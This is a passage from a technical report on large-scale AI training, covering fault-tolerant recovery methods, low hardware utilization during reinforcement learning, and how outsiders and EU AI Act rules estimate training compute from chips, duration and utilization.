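3. The surviving replicas agree on who is still running and reconnect without the failed one. Nvidia's standard communication library makes this difficult because the GPUs drive the exchange. In Meta's version, the host's CPU manages the connections, while the GPUs move the data and add it up.
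4. Training continues with 11 replicas. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a replacement server and restarts.
5. Suppose the restarted replica is ready when the others begin step 100. It spends that step copying the weights and optimizer state from after step 99 from a healthy replica. It does no training of its own and contributes a gradient of zero. Adding zero leaves the sum unchanged, so all 12 replicas apply the same update and start step 101 with identical weights.

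The surviving replicas lose at most the step in progress and don't have to return to an old checkpoint. The run still saves a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps in case the whole system has to restart.

### From 44% to 80%

Meta calculates the benefit by assuming a failure every 18 minutes. If the whole cluster stops for 10 minutes after each one, it trains for the remaining 8:

8 / 18 = 44%

With the new method, the failed replica still takes 10 minutes to recover. But the cluster stands still for only 3 of them and trains with 11 of its 12 replicas during the other 7:

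(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

Salpekar and colleagues print 11/18 instead of 11/12. The printed fraction would give 68%, but 11/12 matches the number of replicas and gives their figure of 80%.

The 3 minutes is Meta's estimate, based on its only full-scale test. Engineers killed one replica, which stalled the cluster for about three minutes, and the replica caused another stall of about 100 seconds when it rejoined. Using the full 4 minutes and 40 seconds lowers the result to 72%. To reach its estimate, Meta subtracts 90 seconds for two problems it found afterward: a feature that smooths out sudden changes in power use, and a bug that caused unnecessary reconnections. Meta had found solutions to both but had not repeated the test.

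The 18-minute interval between failures is even less certain. If failures came every 50 minutes, the same calculation would give 80% without the new method and 93% with it, a gain of 13 points instead of 36.

The 44% figure is also based on evenly spaced failures. If failures come at random, some occur during a recovery, so two recoveries partly overlap and a conventional run would be training 57% of the time. The true figure would be lower than 57%, because Meta's calculation leaves out the work that such a run repeats from its last checkpoint.

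The test measured about 450 TFLOP/s per GPU whether 12 or 11 replicas were running, and about the same without the fault-tolerant software. In a separate benchmark, the modified gradient exchange was nearly as fast as Nvidia's.

The main drawback is that one broken server takes 8,192 GPUs out of training for about 10 minutes, which cuts the cluster's throughput by 8%. Google's run lost only about 3% when it dropped a slice. Smaller replicas would reduce the loss, but each replica has to store the whole model, so every GPU would need to hold more of it. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved some of the optimizer's data to host memory. Fetching that data back takes about 60 milliseconds per gigabyte.

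### Does a missing replica harm the model?

While a replica is missing, each update uses less data than planned. When the replica returns, it continues through its data from where it left off, so the run skips no data, but the data order and batch sizes change.

Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect of losing replicas on 256 H100s. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens and began removing replicas after 200 billion. In the harshest setting, they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more for short periods, but by the end the researchers could not distinguish it from that of an undisturbed run. Tests of coding, reasoning, math and general text showed the same pattern. The researchers smoothed out some of the fluctuations by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of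 each update, in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy replicas.

The outages in this test were much longer than those Meta expects on a large cluster, which makes the result more reassuring. But the models were small. The full-scale test used a dense model with at least hundreds of times as many active parameters, and it was too short to show an effect on quality.

### Simulating 600,000 GPUs

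In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose keeping every batch complete when a group of GPUs fails by having the surviving groups do its work. Each group is assigned several shares of the data, in an order that differs from group to group. Until a failure occurs, every group computes only its first share. Once groups start to fail, the others also compute a second share, in an order chosen so that together they still cover all the data. Ordinary replication wastes more computation because every group computes all its shares in every step.

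The evidence comes entirely from simulation. Lee and colleagues modeled 600,000 H100s with a failure every 5 minutes and a one-hour full restart, both figures extrapolated from smaller clusters. A run that relied only on checkpoints made almost no progress. With ordinary replication, training took 3.9 to 6.1 times as long as it would without failures, depending on the number of groups. With SPARe, it took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long.

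With SPARe, the simulated cluster made only 34–43% of the training progress it could have made without failures. It was available 87–97% of the time, but most of its arithmetic was redundant, so its availability is not directly comparable to ByteDance's and Google's results.

Even this may be optimistic, because the simulation assumes that the system detects a failure within about 5 seconds and reconnects in 0.1 seconds. If detection took 60 seconds, as in Meta's test, a failure every 5 minutes would take up another fifth of the time. At that failure rate, Meta's own method would leave at most 40% of the time for training, even if each stall lasted only 3 minutes. Lee and colleagues did not include Meta's method in their comparison.

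### A controlled comparison on eight GPUs

*FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared eight recovery methods, with seven ways of dividing the work, on the same eight V100s. That is too few GPUs for its percentages to carry over to frontier runs, but the experiments show what the costs depend on.

Detection time depended almost entirely on the timeout setting in PyTorch, the software the researchers used. When they killed one worker in an unprotected run, six of eight configurations stopped, and the surviving workers took 600 to 615 seconds to report a problem. The default timeout is 600 seconds. Lowering it to 30 seconds cut detection time to 30 seconds. A short timeout has no drawback while training runs normally, but one that is too short could trigger on a slow step that isn't a failure.

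Saving checkpoints to memory sometimes slowed training more than saving them to disk. In ordinary data-parallel training with a save every 100 steps, disk checkpoints slowed training by 0.5% and in-memory copies by 3.8%. This was because one GPU wrote the file to disk while the others kept working, whereas all eight had to take part in copying to memory. With tensor parallelism and a larger model, the in-memory method added 176% to training time, because the training steps were so short that one save took longer than 100 of them.

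Copying the state after every step added 372% to the step time in the data-parallel test, compared with under 0.9% for ByteRobust. Each copy took about 0.4 seconds, while each step took only 0.1 seconds, and the program did not overlap the copying with computation.

Another method saves only when the system receives a warning that a machine is about to fail. It adds no overhead until then, but the save took about 0.9 seconds for the small model and 10 seconds for the larger ones. If the warning comes too late for the save to finish, or not at all, the unsaved work is lost. Aupy and colleagues calculate that it is better to ignore such warnings shortly after a checkpoint, when little work would be lost, and to act on them later in the interval between checkpoints.

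The recovery times in this comparison are weaker evidence than the overheads. Aljbab and Barrak observed a recovery, or training that continued without one, in only 10 of 133 workable combinations. For the rest, they calculated lower bounds, mostly from data-transfer speeds. In separate tests, actual loading took 20–120% longer than calculated.

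## Is hardware used less well in reinforcement learning than in pretraining?

Measured by MFU, chips do much less useful arithmetic in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, mainly because most of them are generating text. The chips that update the weights can be about as efficient as in pretraining while they are running, but they are often idle until more text has been generated. Direct evidence from the largest runs is scarce because their developers rarely publish utilization for reinforcement learning.

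### What happens in a step

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining to improve a model at tasks such as solving math problems or writing software. Each step has four parts:

1. The model generates several answers to each problem. For agentic tasks, an answer is a whole session in which the model runs commands in an environment, such as a software project, and reads the results.
2. A program or another model scores the answers.
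3. The training software updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem.
4. The chips that generate answers load the new weights.

Only the third part resembles a pretraining step. Generation took over 70% of the time in the synchronous runs that *ROSE* (2026) describes. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of up to 83.1% for reasoning tasks.

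### One token at a time

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each weight thousands of times after fetching it from memory. In generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read all the weights to produce one more token of an answer. The only way to get more arithmetic out of each read is to generate many answers in parallel.

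For example, the weights of a dense model with 32 billion parameters take up 64 GB in BF16. Producing the next token for B answers takes 2 × 32 billion × B FLOP, so the chip performs B FLOP for each byte of weights it reads. An H100 needs about 295 FLOP per byte to keep its matrix circuits busy. With eight answers in parallel, memory speed therefore limits MFU to about 8/295, or 2.7%.

Long answers lower the limit, because attention also has to read the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, which differ for each answer. A model with 64 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values 128 numbers wide, stores 0.26 MB per token, or 2.6 GB for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

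| Answers in parallel | FLOP per byte, short answers | Highest possible MFU | FLOP per byte, 10,000-token answers | Highest possible MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 1 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 2.7% | 6 | 2.0% |
| 64 | 64 | 22% | 18 | 6.0% |
| 256 | 256 | 87% | 22 | 7.6% |

Counting the arithmetic in attention would raise the figures for long answers by about a fifth. Even then, MFU could not exceed about 10%, however many answers were generated in parallel. Memory would run out before MFU reached that limit, because the keys and values for 256 long answers take up 671 GB, more than eight H100s can hold.

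Measured figures are lower still. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model, describes a two-hour benchmark in which eight A100s generated answers and eight others trained. With the institute's older software, the generating GPUs produced 881 tokens per second, reached an MFU of 0.30%, and used 12.9% of their memory bandwidth. After several improvements, they produced 2,949 tokens per second, reached 1.01% MFU, and used 43.2% of the bandwidth. Using all the bandwidth would have raised MFU only to 2.3% at the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. The share of memory bandwidth in use is therefore a better measure of efficiency than MFU for chips that generate text.

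A chip processes input tokens more efficiently than it generates new ones, because it can process the tokens of a prompt or a command's output together. This matters in agentic tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's chips processed more new input tokens than they generated for much of the run, even though they could reuse stored results for over 94% of the input.

### Waiting for answers, tools and weights

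Answers vary widely in length. In Beam's run, the median answer took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. In roughly one in five training steps, at least one answer had taken more than six hours.

As the short answers finish, each read of the weights serves fewer answers. Sheng and colleagues found that on H800s, generating the next token for fewer than 8 answers takes nearly as long as for 64. GPUs that finish all their answers early sit idle until the last answers are done. *TIDE* (2026) reports that this waiting wasted up to 30% of GPU-hours in synchronous training. When inefficiently used GPUs are counted along with idle ones, each step lost between 17% and 40% of its GPU-hours.

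Adding GPUs speeds up generation only up to a point, because the model still has to generate the longest answer one token at a time. In *ROSE*'s tests, adding GPUs cut generation time for an 8-billion-parameter model from 607 to 435 seconds.

Filling each free slot with a new problem avoids some of the waste. Answers in one of the Olmo 3 runs averaged 14,628 tokens, with a maximum of about 32,000, so leaving slots empty until the whole batch finished would have wasted up to 54% of the generating capacity. In the benchmark, though, filling the slots raised speed by only 11%, while loading new weights without waiting for all the answers to finish more than doubled it.

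GPUs can also sit idle while tools run. *JigsawRL* (2026) reports that these pauses can take up more than half of total time when tools are slow, for example when a model searches documents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which the same GPUs alternate between generating and training, and tools keep running while the GPUs train. A paused session's keys and values stay in GPU memory until another session needs the space, then move to the host's memory. If that fills up too, the system discards them and must reprocess the session's text later.

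Many systems use separate GPUs for generating answers and for training. A fixed split leaves some GPUs idle because the demand for generation peaks just after a weight update, then falls until only a few long answers are still being generated. The system in *Let It Flow* (2025) moves some of the generating GPUs to training when demand falls and returns them afterward.

When training and generation run on separate groups of GPUs, new weights also have to be sent from one group to the other. Sheng and colleagues found that preparing a 4 GB piece of a 32-billion-parameter model for storage took about 8 seconds, and sending it over an ordinary network took another 10 to 20. Their system, Laminar, keeps the latest weights in the host memory of the generating machines. The training GPUs send new weights to one of these machines, which takes 1.4 seconds for a 72-billion-parameter model, and then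 continue training while that machine passes the weights to the others.

### Learning from slightly old answers

Asynchronous training avoids much of the waiting by running generation and training at the same time. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang et al., 2026) measured the gain while training a 27-billion-parameter model on software tasks with eight B200 GPUs, using four to generate answers and four to train.

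In the synchronous version, generating and scoring took 650 seconds, and training then took 646. The training GPUs were idle for 49.5% of each step and averaged 24.0% MFU. This implies an MFU of about 48% while they were working, which would be a good result in pretraining. When they trained on the previous batch of answers while the other GPUs generated the next batch, MFU rose to 45.4% and steps were 1.89 times as fast.

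The drawback is that the model learns from answers that an older version of itself wrote, while the standard update assumes that the current version wrote them. If the two versions would choose different words, the update pushes the model in a slightly wrong direction. Software can compensate by weighting each token by how likely the current version would be to produce it, usually with a cap so that a few tokens don't dominate the update.

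Kang and colleagues found a way to keep the GPUs busy without using old answers. GRPO can't compare the answers to a problem until all of them have been scored, but most of the arithmetic doesn't depend on the comparison. Their software computes each answer's gradient as soon as its score arrives and adds it to two running sums, one weighted by score and one unweighted. When the last score arrives, the software combines the sums to get the same update it would have computed by waiting.

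This method reached 45.9% MFU, about the same as asynchronous training. After 128 GPU-hours, its models solved 1.27 to 2.47 percentage points more of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, within three attempts. Steps took about the same time with both methods, so the old answers probably explain the difference. But 2.47 points is only about a dozen of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

Laminar trains on answers generated by older versions of the model but is designed to keep those versions recent. Each group of generating GPUs works at its own pace and loads the latest weights whenever it finishes a batch. When several groups have only a few long answers left, the system moves those answers onto fewer GPUs so the others can start new batches. Moving the answers raised generation speed by 26% in a test on 128 GPUs. The answers never came from weights more than four versions old.

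Sheng and colleagues tested Laminar on up to 1,024 H800s with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On math problems, it processed on average 2.56 times as many tokens per second as verl, a synchronous system, and about 5.5 times as many in the best case. It was 1.39 times as fast as AReaL, an asynchronous system that switches to new weights in the middle of an answer.

Higher throughput didn't always mean faster learning. The asynchronous systems other than Laminar processed more tokens per second than verl but learned more slowly. Laminar's reward rose 1.77 times as fast as verl's with the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.59 times as fast with the 32-billion-parameter one.

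Other teams report better results. *Olmo 3* reports that switching weights mid-answer made training up to four times as fast without reducing accuracy. Beam trained on tokens from weights that were on average five versions old, and its benchmark scores still rose steadily. Reflection doesn't report a synchronous run for comparison, so it's unclear whether Beam would have learned more from each answer if the answers had been fresher.

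Separating generation from training also makes hardware failures less disruptive. When Sheng and colleagues shut down a generating machine, training continued with at most a slight drop in speed, and full generating capacity returned after about four minutes. In Beam's reinforcement learning, only about 16% of failures affected the training GPUs and forced the whole job to restart.

### What large runs have published

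The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives MFU for pretraining and for the later stages with longer texts, but not for reinforcement learning. It reports that reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks, with as many as 8,576 generating and 1,920 training. If the job ran at full size throughout, it took 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million used for pretraining.

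Even the training GPUs probably had a lower MFU than the 21% reached in pretraining. They processed long texts, which had already reduced MFU to between 7.7% and 13.7% in the preceding stages. They also repeated the entire forward pass to save memory, which hadn't been necessary in pretraining.

For its 32-billion-parameter model, the Allen Institute used 20 eight-GPU machines to generate answers and 8 to train. The training machines waited for data 75% of the time. *Olmo 3* concludes that generation used about 5 times as much GPU time as training, but these figures imply 10 times, because there were 2.5 times as many generation machines and the training machines were working only 25% of the time. The paper's figure of 14 times for the 7-billion-parameter model follows from its inputs. The MFU of 1% comes from the small benchmark, not from either of these runs.

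Sheng and colleagues report tokens per second but not MFU. Most frontier laboratories don't publish utilization for any training phase of their current models, so outsiders can't tell how much lower it is during reinforcement learning. According to Sheng and colleagues, xAI has run a reinforcement learning job on 200,000 GPUs. Generation for such jobs could partly explain the 11% utilization in xAI's leaked memo.

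### How to count the FLOP

The 6-FLOP rule covers only the training part of a step. Generating a token takes another forward pass, which uses two operations per active parameter, so a token that the model generates once and trains on once requires about eight operations per active parameter.

The total is higher if some answers aren't used in training. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when all the answers get the same score, so one method generates answers to three times as many problems as it trains on. Generation then takes six operations per parameter for every token used in training, which brings the total to 12. Models that score the answers require additional operations.

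Measured utilization depends as much on which chips are counted as on which operations are counted. Kang and colleagues count only the four training GPUs and only the training FLOP. The table shows their results recalculated for all eight GPUs. Its last row assumes that the generating GPUs process each token exactly once.

| What the figure counts | Synchronous | ThunderSync |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP, four training GPUs | 24% | 46% |
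| Training FLOP, all eight GPUs | 12% | 23% |
| Training and generation FLOP, all eight GPUs | 16% | 31% |

The first row is useful for engineers who want to keep the training GPUs busy. The last row is closer to what the whole system achieved and is the one to compare with pretraining utilization, which is calculated over all the chips.

A single utilization figure for a whole model becomes more misleading as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the GPU-hours. Pretraining accounted for less than a third of the GPU-hours in Beam's two main phases. Pretraining's model FLOP came to about 13% of the hardware's peak over the full 21.9 days. If reinforcement learning averaged 5%, which is only a guess, the two phases together would average about 7.5%. Applying the published 21% to all the GPU-hours would then overstate the computation almost threefold.

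Developers could prevent this by publishing GPU-hours, training FLOP and generation FLOP separately for each phase.

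## How closely can an outsider estimate a run's utilization?

An outsider who knows which chips a pretraining run used, how many and for how long can usually estimate its FLOP to within a factor of two. For a dense model trained in a 16-bit format, the error is more likely to be about 30%. Both margins include only the error from not knowing utilization. Outsiders often have to guess the chip count and the duration too, which adds to the error.

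### Llama 3 405B as a test

Meta published the training FLOP, chip-hours and MFU of Llama 3 405B, so readers can estimate utilization from the first two and compare it with the reported MFU. The model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100-hours. At the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the GPUs could have performed 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Meta gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so end-to-end utilization was 34.6%, below the 38–43% that Meta reported as MFU.

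The inputs look sound. The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP matches the 6-FLOP rule for training 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, the size of Meta's training set. The GPU-hours correspond to 78 days on 16,384 GPUs, which is compatible with the 54-day period in which Meta counted interruptions.

Downtime explains part of the gap, since the card's total GPU time presumably includes it and MFU doesn't. At an MFU of 41%, downtime could explain the whole gap only if effective training time was 84%, but Meta reported more than 90% for those 54 days. The rest is probably attention, which the 6-FLOP rule leaves out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP with attention and longer texts included. Counting half of the comparisons between tokens gives about the same total.

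| What the count includes | Total FLOP | Share of peak | Effective training time needed to match 41% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-FLOP rule only | 3.8 × 10^25 | 34.6% | 84% |
| Half of the attention comparisons | 4.06 × 10^25 | 37.0% | 90% |
| All of the attention comparisons | up to 4.35 × 10^25 | 39.6% | 97% |

Meta doesn't explain how it counted attention, and both fuller counts fit its figures. NVIDIA appears to count all the comparisons in its benchmark of the same model, which puts the work per token 9% above the 6-FLOP rule's estimate. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures lowered the run's utilization by only about 1%, which would favor the full count.

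The average MFU is uncertain by a percentage point or two. Meta used smaller batches for the first 2.87 trillion tokens, almost a fifth of the total, and its published settings don't cover that stage.

An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 16% above Meta's figure and 8% above the count by Erben and colleagues. The estimate would have been 13% below Meta's figure at 30% utilization and 44% above it at 50%.

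### What analysts assume

Analysts mostly base their estimate of a run's utilization on other runs. Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but said they were unsure which rate was best. If a developer hasn't published a figure, Epoch AI uses comparable models from about the same time, and its typical range is 30–50%. It has few models to choose from, with utilization estimates for only 22 in its analysis of compute growth.

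In Epoch AI's study *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues took utilization from each model's original publication where they could. They often knew a model's training FLOP but not its chip-hours, so they estimated the chip-hours by dividing the FLOP by the achieved speed per chip. With this method, assuming too high a utilization leads to underestimates of both the chip-hours and the cost. They treat their chip-hours as accurate only to within a factor of three, which presumably includes the error in utilization.

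*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes an MFU of 40% when converting chips to FLOP. Its summary doesn't justify the figure. That figure is reasonable for pretraining a dense model, but Dean applies it to all of a leading AI company's computing. Dean projects that in 2027 such a company would use about 20% of its computing to generate training data and 35% for research experiments. Text generation often runs at an MFU of a few percent, so the forecast's FLOP totals are probably too high. Its growth rates are less affected because a constant error cancels out.

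Denain and Wu's range of 15–35%, for two Chinese developers, is the lowest of these. Erben and colleagues give the widest range, 20–60%, but take it from earlier work by Sevilla and others. Sevilla and Heim contributed to both works, so the two estimates are not independent.

### Is 30–50% defensible?

Of the 15 large runs and system tests with published or derivable figures, 10 fall between 30% and 50% of the chips' 16-bit peak. GPT-3, EngGPT2 and Beam are below the range, and MegaScale and Pangu Ultra are above it. Most of the figures are for steady running, so downtime would lower them a little. The range is a fair default for a dense model trained in a 16-bit format, but it fails in several other cases:

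- **Mixtures of experts on the newest chips.** Beam achieved only 13% end-to-end. Assuming 40% would overstate its pretraining FLOP threefold.
- **Less optimized runs.** EngGPT2 averaged 21% on A100s, a chip on which other teams had reached about 50%.
- **Later training stages.** Beam and EngGPT2 each had a later stage with a utilization of about 8%, and chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning can be at 1%.
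- **FP8 runs, if the analyst uses the FP8 peak.** For DeepSeek-V3, assuming 40% would overstate the FLOP by 16% with the BF16 peak and by 130% with the FP8 peak.

Using the BF16 peak for every run is therefore safer, whatever format the developer chose. An analyst who knows nothing about the model could then assume 25% utilization. A range from half to double that, 12.5–50%, covers nearly all the published pretraining runs. Knowing more about the run narrows the range. The ranges below are judgments based on few runs, and the one for GB200s and GB300s rests mainly on Beam.

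| What the outsider knows about the pretraining run | Plausible end-to-end utilization (BF16 peak) |
|---|---|
| Only the chips and the duration | 12–50% |
| Dense model, 16-bit, A100s or H100s | 33–50% |
| Mixture of experts, A100s or H100s | 15–40% |
| Mixture of experts in BF16, GB200s or GB300s | 10–25% |

The size of the cluster adds little, except that a very small model spread over many chips may be well below the usual range.

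A developer's past utilization figures are useful if the chip and the model type stay the same. Meta's 49% for LLaMA on A100s would have overstated Llama 3's end-to-end utilization on H100s by a factor of 1.4. Huawei's dense model and its mixture-of-experts model differed so much in utilization that neither figure would have been a good estimate of the other.

### The European Commission's method

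Under the EU's AI Act, developers have to estimate their own training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let them choose any sufficiently accurate method and describe two. One counts operations from the model's architecture, using the 6-FLOP rule for large dense language models. (A footnote calls a model large if it has far more parameters than one-twelfth of its context length in tokens. Practically every language model passes that test, so the Commission probably meant the model's width.)

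The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak throughput and U the average utilization. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

The guidelines describe U only as the average GPU utilization "for the duration of use". The formula multiplies U by the whole duration, so U must include downtime. A developer who enters the MFU of steady running will therefore overstate the total. HFU would also be too high, because it includes recomputation, which developers need not count. They must count every operation equally regardless of number format, so U and H must refer to the same format.

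The worst misreading of "utilization" would be to treat it as the share of time in which a chip is running any program at all, which is what common monitoring tools mean by "GPU utilization". That share can be close to 100% during training, and using it for Llama 3 would make the estimated FLOP total almost three times too high.

The estimate has to be accurate to within 30% in the developer's "best judgement", and the developer has to document the method, assumptions and uncertainties. If the chip count and hours are exact, the utilization figure can be off by the full 30%. An assumed utilization of 40% would then be accurate enough if the true value was between 28% and 52%. The European Commission assumes 50% in its examples, which would be accurate enough for true values between 35% and 65%. Llama 3 405B's utilization was either 34.6%, just outside that range, or 37%, inside it, depending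 on how one counts attention.

One of those examples appears to be off by far more. The Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for "Model H", an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100-hours. These details match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. NVIDIA's copy of the Llama model card lists the same number of H100-hours and up to 9 trillion training tokens, and Replicate's copy gives the exact size, 1.23 billion parameters. By the 6-FLOP rule, training Llama 3.2 1B took about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the Commission's figure. If Model H is Llama 3.2 1B, its utilization was about 5%, or somewhat more with attention included.

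Utilization also differs between the activities that count toward the EU's compute total. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, developers must count the compute used to generate any synthetic training data they haven't made public, including samples they discarded. Applying pretraining's utilization to the chip-hours spent generating that data would greatly overstate the FLOP.

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a model's design than parameter and token counts do. Unlike the Commission, they define utilization as MFU. They also compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. Even with good information, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than the Commission's margin.

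Their suggested guidance combines the two estimates in a harmonic mean, which is always closer to the lower one. Estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would give 9.6 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, while an ordinary average would give exactly 10^25.

### How EngGPT2's developer classified it

Engineering Group used the hardware method to classify EngGPT2. Ciarfaglia and colleagues multiplied the A100's peak throughput by the measured MFU and the GPU-hours of each phase. The total, including a small allowance for post-training, was 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. They concluded that EngGPT2 is a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act but doesn't pose systemic risk.

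The conclusion about systemic risk holds at any utilization, because even at 100% the 253,000 GPU-hours would have produced less than 3 × 10^23 FLOP. But the European Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose only if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. By Engineering Group's own count, EngGPT2 was below that level, so the company accepted a classification that the criterion didn't require.

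An outsider could easily have concluded instead that the run used more than 10^23 FLOP. The same GPU-hours give 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at the usual assumption of 40% utilization, and the total exceeds 10^23 at any utilization above 35%.

### Two clusters and the 10^25 threshold

Utilization matters more the closer a run is to the threshold. The table shows the FLOP that two hypothetical H100 clusters would deliver at different levels of end-to-end utilization, relative to the BF16 peak.

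| Utilization | 5,000 H100s for 60 days | 100,000 H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 2.6 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 39% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 |

The smaller cluster crosses the threshold only if utilization is above 39%, which is in the middle of the usual range. The run probably stays below the threshold if the model is a mixture of experts, and is about equally likely to fall on either side if the model is dense. The Commission's 30% margin doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because the threshold lies within 30% of every estimate made with a utilization between 30% and 56%. A few extra days of training can also change the result, since at 35% utilization the run would cross the threshold after 67 days.

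The larger cluster would exceed the threshold under almost any assumption about utilization. Even at the 11% in xAI's leaked memo, it would deliver more than eight times the threshold. It could stay below the threshold only if nearly all the chips spent the 90 days on work like the text generation in the Olmo 3 benchmark, which had an MFU of 1%.

The same arithmetic can show whether other runs crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. At full speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 117,000 H100-days. A run with fewer than 210,000 H100-days would need a utilization above 55% to cross the threshold, which is higher than any reported for a large run. A run with more than 1.2 million would cross it even at 10% utilization. Llama 3 405B took 1.3 million, so an outsider can tell that it crossed the threshold without knowing Meta's exact utilization. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 111,000 H800-days, so it would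 have stayed below the threshold even at the full BF16 peak.

### Evidence that would narrow the estimate

Runs between those two limits need better evidence, and some kinds reveal much more about utilization than others.

**Power draw** mainly helps to check a run's chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues estimate that during training, GPUs draw about 75% of their rated power on average, and Google's TPUs 43%. Dividing a run's energy use by the expected draw per chip gives the chip-hours. Erben and colleagues suggest this check to regulators. But chips also use power when they move data or repeat the forward pass, so a high draw doesn't prove a high MFU.

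An outsider with a detailed power record could estimate how much time a run lost by looking for drops in power use. While training Llama 3, Meta saw power use change by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs waited for a checkpoint or when the job stopped.

Published energy figures may add no information beyond the number of GPU-hours. Meta's emissions figures for the three Llama 3.1 models all come to about 290 tons of CO2 per million GPU-hours, because Meta calculated them from each GPU's rated power of 700 watts.

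Hardware counters give an upper limit on useful arithmetic because they also count recomputation and lost steps. If the counters show 45% utilization and the program recomputes the whole forward pass, MFU is at most about 34%. Cloud providers can collect some data of this kind about their customers. Erben and colleagues warn that simple versions, based on cluster size or network traffic, give only an upper bound on training compute.

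Job logs are the most useful evidence. They record when each step finished and when the run restarted, so an outsider can use them to calculate the effective training time. With the model's dimensions and the number of tokens per step, the outsider can also calculate MFU. On 100,000 GPUs, a full log for every chip would be unwieldy, so Erben and colleagues suggest letting developers submit averages for the whole run.

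**Checkpoints** contain the weights, which reveal the number of parameters. They usually record the step number as well, so two checkpoints saved a known time apart show how fast the run progressed. Suppose that two checkpoints from Llama 3's main stage were 1,000 steps and two hours apart. At 16.8 million tokens per step, those steps would have needed 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule. The 16,384 GPUs could have performed 1.17 × 10^23 FLOP in two hours, so utilization would have been 35%, with any downtime counted as part of the two hours. The checkpoints alone may not show how many tokens were in each step, and for a mixture of experts, the analyst also needs to know how many experts each token used.

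### How a developer could misstate utilization

A developer that wants to look efficient can report utilization from its best stretch of steps, count recomputation or all attention comparisons, including masked ones, leave out restarts, or divide an FP8 run's throughput by the BF16 peak without saying so. Multiplying such a figure by the run's total chip-hours overstates its FLOP.

A developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold can instead report a slow stage as typical, or subtract downtime from a figure that already includes it. It can also give a correct percentage without saying which peak it refers to. Suppose the run on 5,000 H100s used FP8 and reached 45% of the BF16 peak, for a total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could report 22.5%, which is correct relative to the FP8 peak. A regulator who applied that percentage to the BF16 peak would estimate 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well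 below the threshold.

Comparing the result with an estimate based on parameters and tokens would reveal the discrepancy if the developer reported those two numbers honestly. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference as evidence of non-compliance only if it is more than tenfold, a test that a developer that halved its utilization would pass.
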